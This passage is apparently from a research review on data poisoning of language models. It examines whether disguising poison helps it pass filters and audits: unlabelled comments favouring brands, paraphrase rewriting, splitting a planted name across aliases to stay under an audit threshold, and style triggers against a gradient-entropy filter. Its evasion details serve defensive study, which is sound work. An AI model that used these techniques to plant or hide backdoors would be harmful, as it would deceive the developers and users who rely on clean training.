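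$$1 - (1 - \text{TV})^m$$

Five poisoned samples, each with a total variation distance (TV) of 0.10 from clean text, can raise an attack's chance of success by at most 41 percentage points. For 250 samples with a TV of only 0.02, the limit is above 99 points, even though the best possible detector would have a balanced accuracy of 51% on single samples. Poison that is almost identical to clean text could therefore work if there is enough of it, but poison that is fully identical can't. Esfandiari and colleagues prove a similar result, that no poisoned item can be exchangeable with clean data. Experiments are needed to measure how much effect real attacks lose through disguise.

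### Poisoned comments in three formats

Graf and colleagues wrote short texts that favour one of two rivals: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. Each text is a question followed by an answer. The first format labels them "User" and "Assistant", so the text looks like a chat transcript. The second uses "Q" and "A", and the third has no labels, so the text could pass for two remarks in a comment thread.

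The researchers mixed these texts into web data and trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They then gave the models instruction tuning, further training on clean examples of requests and good answers, which developers use to turn a raw model into a chatbot. To measure the poison's effect, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to two answers that differed only in which rival they favoured. The table compares models trained with poison as 0.1% of their tokens to clean models of the same size. Each figure is how many percentage points more often the poisoned model assigned the higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice.

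| Parameters | Before tuning: transcript | Before: Q and A | Before: no labels | After tuning: transcript | After: Q and A | After: no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +18.2 | +17.7 | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +19.2 | +19.4 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +19.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +17.9 | +17.4 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
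| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +19.3 | +18.2 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

Before tuning, the format made almost no difference. After tuning, the unlabelled texts had the largest effect of the three formats in the two smallest models and the smallest effect in the other three. This could mean that disguise weakens the poison more in larger models, but the transcripts also had little effect left in those models. The transcripts had less effect at 709 million parameters than at 1.3 billion, which suggests that differences of about two points are noise. The test may also have favoured the transcripts, because the researchers questioned the tuned models in a chat format.

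The researchers also did not run a detector on the three formats, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker gains by removing the labels. A filter that searches for chat labels would miss the unlabelled texts, but they still have a recognisable pattern. One answers a question about comfort with "Citroen offers better comfort in their vehicles than Renault", repeating most of the question. Each experiment also used only 40 texts. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so each text must have appeared roughly 25,000 times at the dose in the table. A defender who counted repeated passages could find all three formats.

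Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison for their command-running agents and found that ordinary prose did at least as well as chat transcripts for every model size and trigger. When the trigger was a file path, the ASR of the prose version after clean post-training rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The ASR was low before post-training and rose once the models had learned the format agents work in from clean examples. In the largest model, it reached 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, and the later stages did not lower it.

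Several differences between the two studies could explain the opposite results. The web is full of opinions about Boeing and Airbus that compete with the poison, while almost nothing competes with the file-path rule. Hu and colleagues also used far more varied documents. Their measure, which requires only one success in 32 attempts, makes a weak backdoor look stronger than an average preference would. The studies don't establish which of these differences mattered, but they show that plain prose doesn't always handicap the attacker.

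### Filters and automatic rewriting

Poison only works if it reaches the training data, and natural wording helped it get there. Graf and colleagues simulated the processing that web pages go through before training, including rules about length and repetition, a language check and a quality classifier. Of the pages whose extracted text contained a planted comment, 5.5% passed every filter, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. After allowing for pages that don't accept comments and for comments lost in text extraction, they estimate that an attacker who tried to comment on every page could reach 0.13% of documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of one large training collection.

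Passing these filters is weak evidence of stealth, because they were not trained to find poison. They score the quality of a whole page, and the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words. The researchers also had a language model revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival. The rest of the page probably affected survival more than the comment's wording did.

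Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how poison survives this rewriting by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted content | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Fluent claim that one company is better | 65.3% |
| The same claim, still as a question and answer | 34.3% |
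| Nonsense-word trigger | 6.7% |
| String of random characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of earlier text | 1.0% |

The rewriting removed nearly all of the odd strings, which were the more conspicuous poison, while about two-thirds of the fluent claims survived. But almost half of the surviving claims had lost their question-and-answer form, which makes them more like the unlabelled texts that had no measurable effect on the largest tuned model. The researchers did not train a model on the rewritten pages, so they can't say how much the surviving claims would have influenced it.

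Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, did train models on rewritten data. They fine-tuned four language models on data containing five kinds of backdoor and measured an average attack success rate (ASR) of 74.6%. Paraphrasing the data before training lowered the average to 41.0%, and giving the rewriting model similar harmless texts as examples lowered it to 30.7%. As with Phantom Transfer, rewriting weakened the attacks but did not stop them.

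### Splitting up the planted phrase

Disguise weakened attacks much more clearly in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), where Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea tried to hide their attacks from their own audit. Their audit examines a model after fine-tuning and doesn't need its training data. The attacks build on *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that train a model to mention something the attacker chose whenever it performs a certain task, such as "Guatemala" when it writes short verses. The task itself acts as the trigger. In *PoisonForge*, ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, gave an average ASR of 38.8%, and the planted content appeared in only 0.47% of responses on other tasks.

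The audit compares the fine-tuned model with its version before fine-tuning. It first measures how much their next-token predictions differ on each of 141 tasks, and shortlists the three tasks where they differ most. For each of the three, it then collects 90 responses from each model and searches for strings of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the original's. The score is the largest share of the fine-tuned model's responses that contain any one such string. In one model, "guatemala" appeared in 78 of 90 verses, for a score of 0.87. A score of at least 0.60 counts as a detection, and the detection margin is the score minus 0.60.

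Sun and colleagues also call an attack successful if its ASR, the share of responses with the planted content, is at least 0.60. If the planted content includes a word that is new to the task, the score can't be lower than the ASR. The audit therefore detects every successful attack of this kind almost by definition, as long as the right task is on the shortlist. Attacks succeeded on 53 of 108 poisoned models, and the full audit identified the target task in 45 of them. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

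To escape, an attacker has to spread the content over several strings so that no single one reaches 60%. Sun and colleagues tested two variants of this disguise. The first expressed the planted name through alternative strings that shared no words, and the second also surrounded those strings with phrases typical of the original model. They applied each variant to the same six attacks, which gave twelve models. When measuring the ASR, they counted any of the alternative strings as a success.

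Disguise lowered both the attack success rate (ASR) and the detection margin in all twelve models, with median changes of −0.556 and −0.244. Only two attacks still had an ASR of at least 0.60, and the audit detected both. In one of them, the score was only four responses out of 90 above the threshold, and the most frequent new string had changed from "michael" to "timing", an incidental word. When given the target task, the scoring stage also flagged five attacks that had lost most of their effect and fallen below the success threshold.

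The sample is small, with one model family, one training seed and only names as targets. Two of the six original attacks had failed even without disguise, so only eight of the twelve models started from a successful attack. Only two of the disguised attacks succeeded, and although the audit caught both, that is too few to show that it resists this kind of disguise.

The same team had earlier trained three models in which the planted content rotated among five aliases. Two of the attacks still worked, and one of those evaded the audit. That attack's most frequent string was still "1997", but the share of responses containing it had fallen from 92% to 42%. Sun and colleagues point out that a name has few natural paraphrases, so a message that people can word in many ways might better survive being split up.

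Some attackers hid their repetition without rewording, by choosing a word the original model already used. One attack put the word "Birds" in 92% of the model's verses, but the audit did not count it as new because it also appeared in the original model's verses. Two of the three successful attacks with this target escaped the audit.

### Detecting poison from training gradients

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine neither the wording of a training sample nor the finished model, but the change that the sample would make to a model during training. For each sample they calculate the gradient, a table of numbers that shows how to adjust the weights in the model's final layer to make the sample's text more probable. A standard technique breaks this table down into independent directions of change and gives the strength $\sigma_j$ of each. Taking the 16 strongest, and writing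 $p_j$ for each one's share of their total strength, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

This quantity, the spectral entropy $H$, is 0 if the whole change is in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. If one direction has 90% of the strength and the others share the rest equally, $H$ is about 0.21. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to score higher because each one trains the model on both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Their filter needs no labelled examples of poison. It discards samples that score above a threshold, which it usually sets in the gap between a low-scoring group and a high-scoring one.

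They tested four attacks on Llama-2-7B, a language model, using four collections of questions and answers with 10% of the samples poisoned. One attack used biblical style as its trigger, and this disguise did not weaken it. Without a defence, its attack success rate (ASR) was between 99.0% and 99.5%, higher in every collection than the rates of the other three attacks, which inserted words or sentences. Its ASR was still at least 92% after applying ONION, the filter for unnatural wording.

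GradSentry caught every poisoned sample in the style tests. It also caught every poisoned sample in eight tests of an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knew the method added ordinary context to the question and kept part of the correct answer. The table compares the collections. The false positive rate (FPR) is calculated from the F1 score and the number of poisoned samples.

| Collection | TPR, style trigger | F1, style trigger | FPR, style trigger | F1, adaptive attack | Clean data discarded when there was no poison |
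|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 71.1% | about 9% | 72.0–72.6% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 99.8–99.9% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 100% | 97.7% | about 0.5% | 97.6–97.8% | 0.6% |

The low F1 scores on WebQA come entirely from false alarms. Clean and poisoned samples overlapped more in this collection, and the filter discarded about a tenth of the clean data whether or not any poison was present.

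The adaptive attack also remained effective without a defence, with an ASR of at least 98% in seven of the eight tests and 66% in the other, on WebQA. But it didn't help the attacker, probably because it left the most conspicuous part of the poison unchanged. In all of these attacks, the poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link. A defender who knew this phrase could find every poisoned sample by searching for it.

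The phrase's length might also explain the high scores. The gradient sums one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction. If the training loss covers only the answer's tokens, as is common in fine-tuning, a two-token answer can't score above $\log 2/\log 16$, or 0.25. Adding a long phrase raises that limit, whether or not the phrase is malicious. A fairer test would include clean answers with harmless additions of the same length, like the matched insertions in the résumé experiment.

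Clean-label poison and Phantom Transfer's short answers contain no such phrase, and Zhao and colleagues tested neither. They also didn't test an attacker who chooses poisoned samples to lower their entropy, which they describe as a stronger attack and leave to future work.

### What the disguise changed

A disguise seems to weaken the poison only if it removes what the model learns from. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a filter for collections of images and captions. A small number of poisoned samples can outweigh a much larger clean collection only if they push the model in the same direction. The filter therefore measures signs of that shared push, such as a phrase that recurs with very different images, instead of oddities that an attacker could remove without weakening the attack. When Li and colleagues varied the strength of five attacks while keeping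 the amount of poison fixed, the stronger versions differed more from clean data on these measures.

Attackers who knew how the filter worked had mixed results. In one attack, changing both images and captions cut the share of poison that the filter caught to 1%, but the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%. In another, using two alternative wordings cut the share caught to 12.7%, and the ASR after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. The second disguise hid most of the shared push from the filter but left enough of it to influence the model.

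The same distinction fits most of the text experiments. Splitting a name into alternative strings broke up the repetition the model was learning from, and the attacks lost most of their effect. Biblical style left the repeated link in place, so both the attack and the signal that GradSentry measures stayed strong. "Birds" also kept its repetition, but it escaped detection because the original model used the word too.

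Two cases fit less well. Removing the labels from the web comments left their claims unchanged, yet the effect disappeared in the larger tuned models, though that difference may be noise. One of the attacks that rotated among five aliases kept most of its effect. An attacker might make up for a disguise that weakens the poison by planting more samples, as the formula at the start of this section allows. None of these studies varied the disguise and the number of samples together, so they don't show how much extra poison a given disguise would require.
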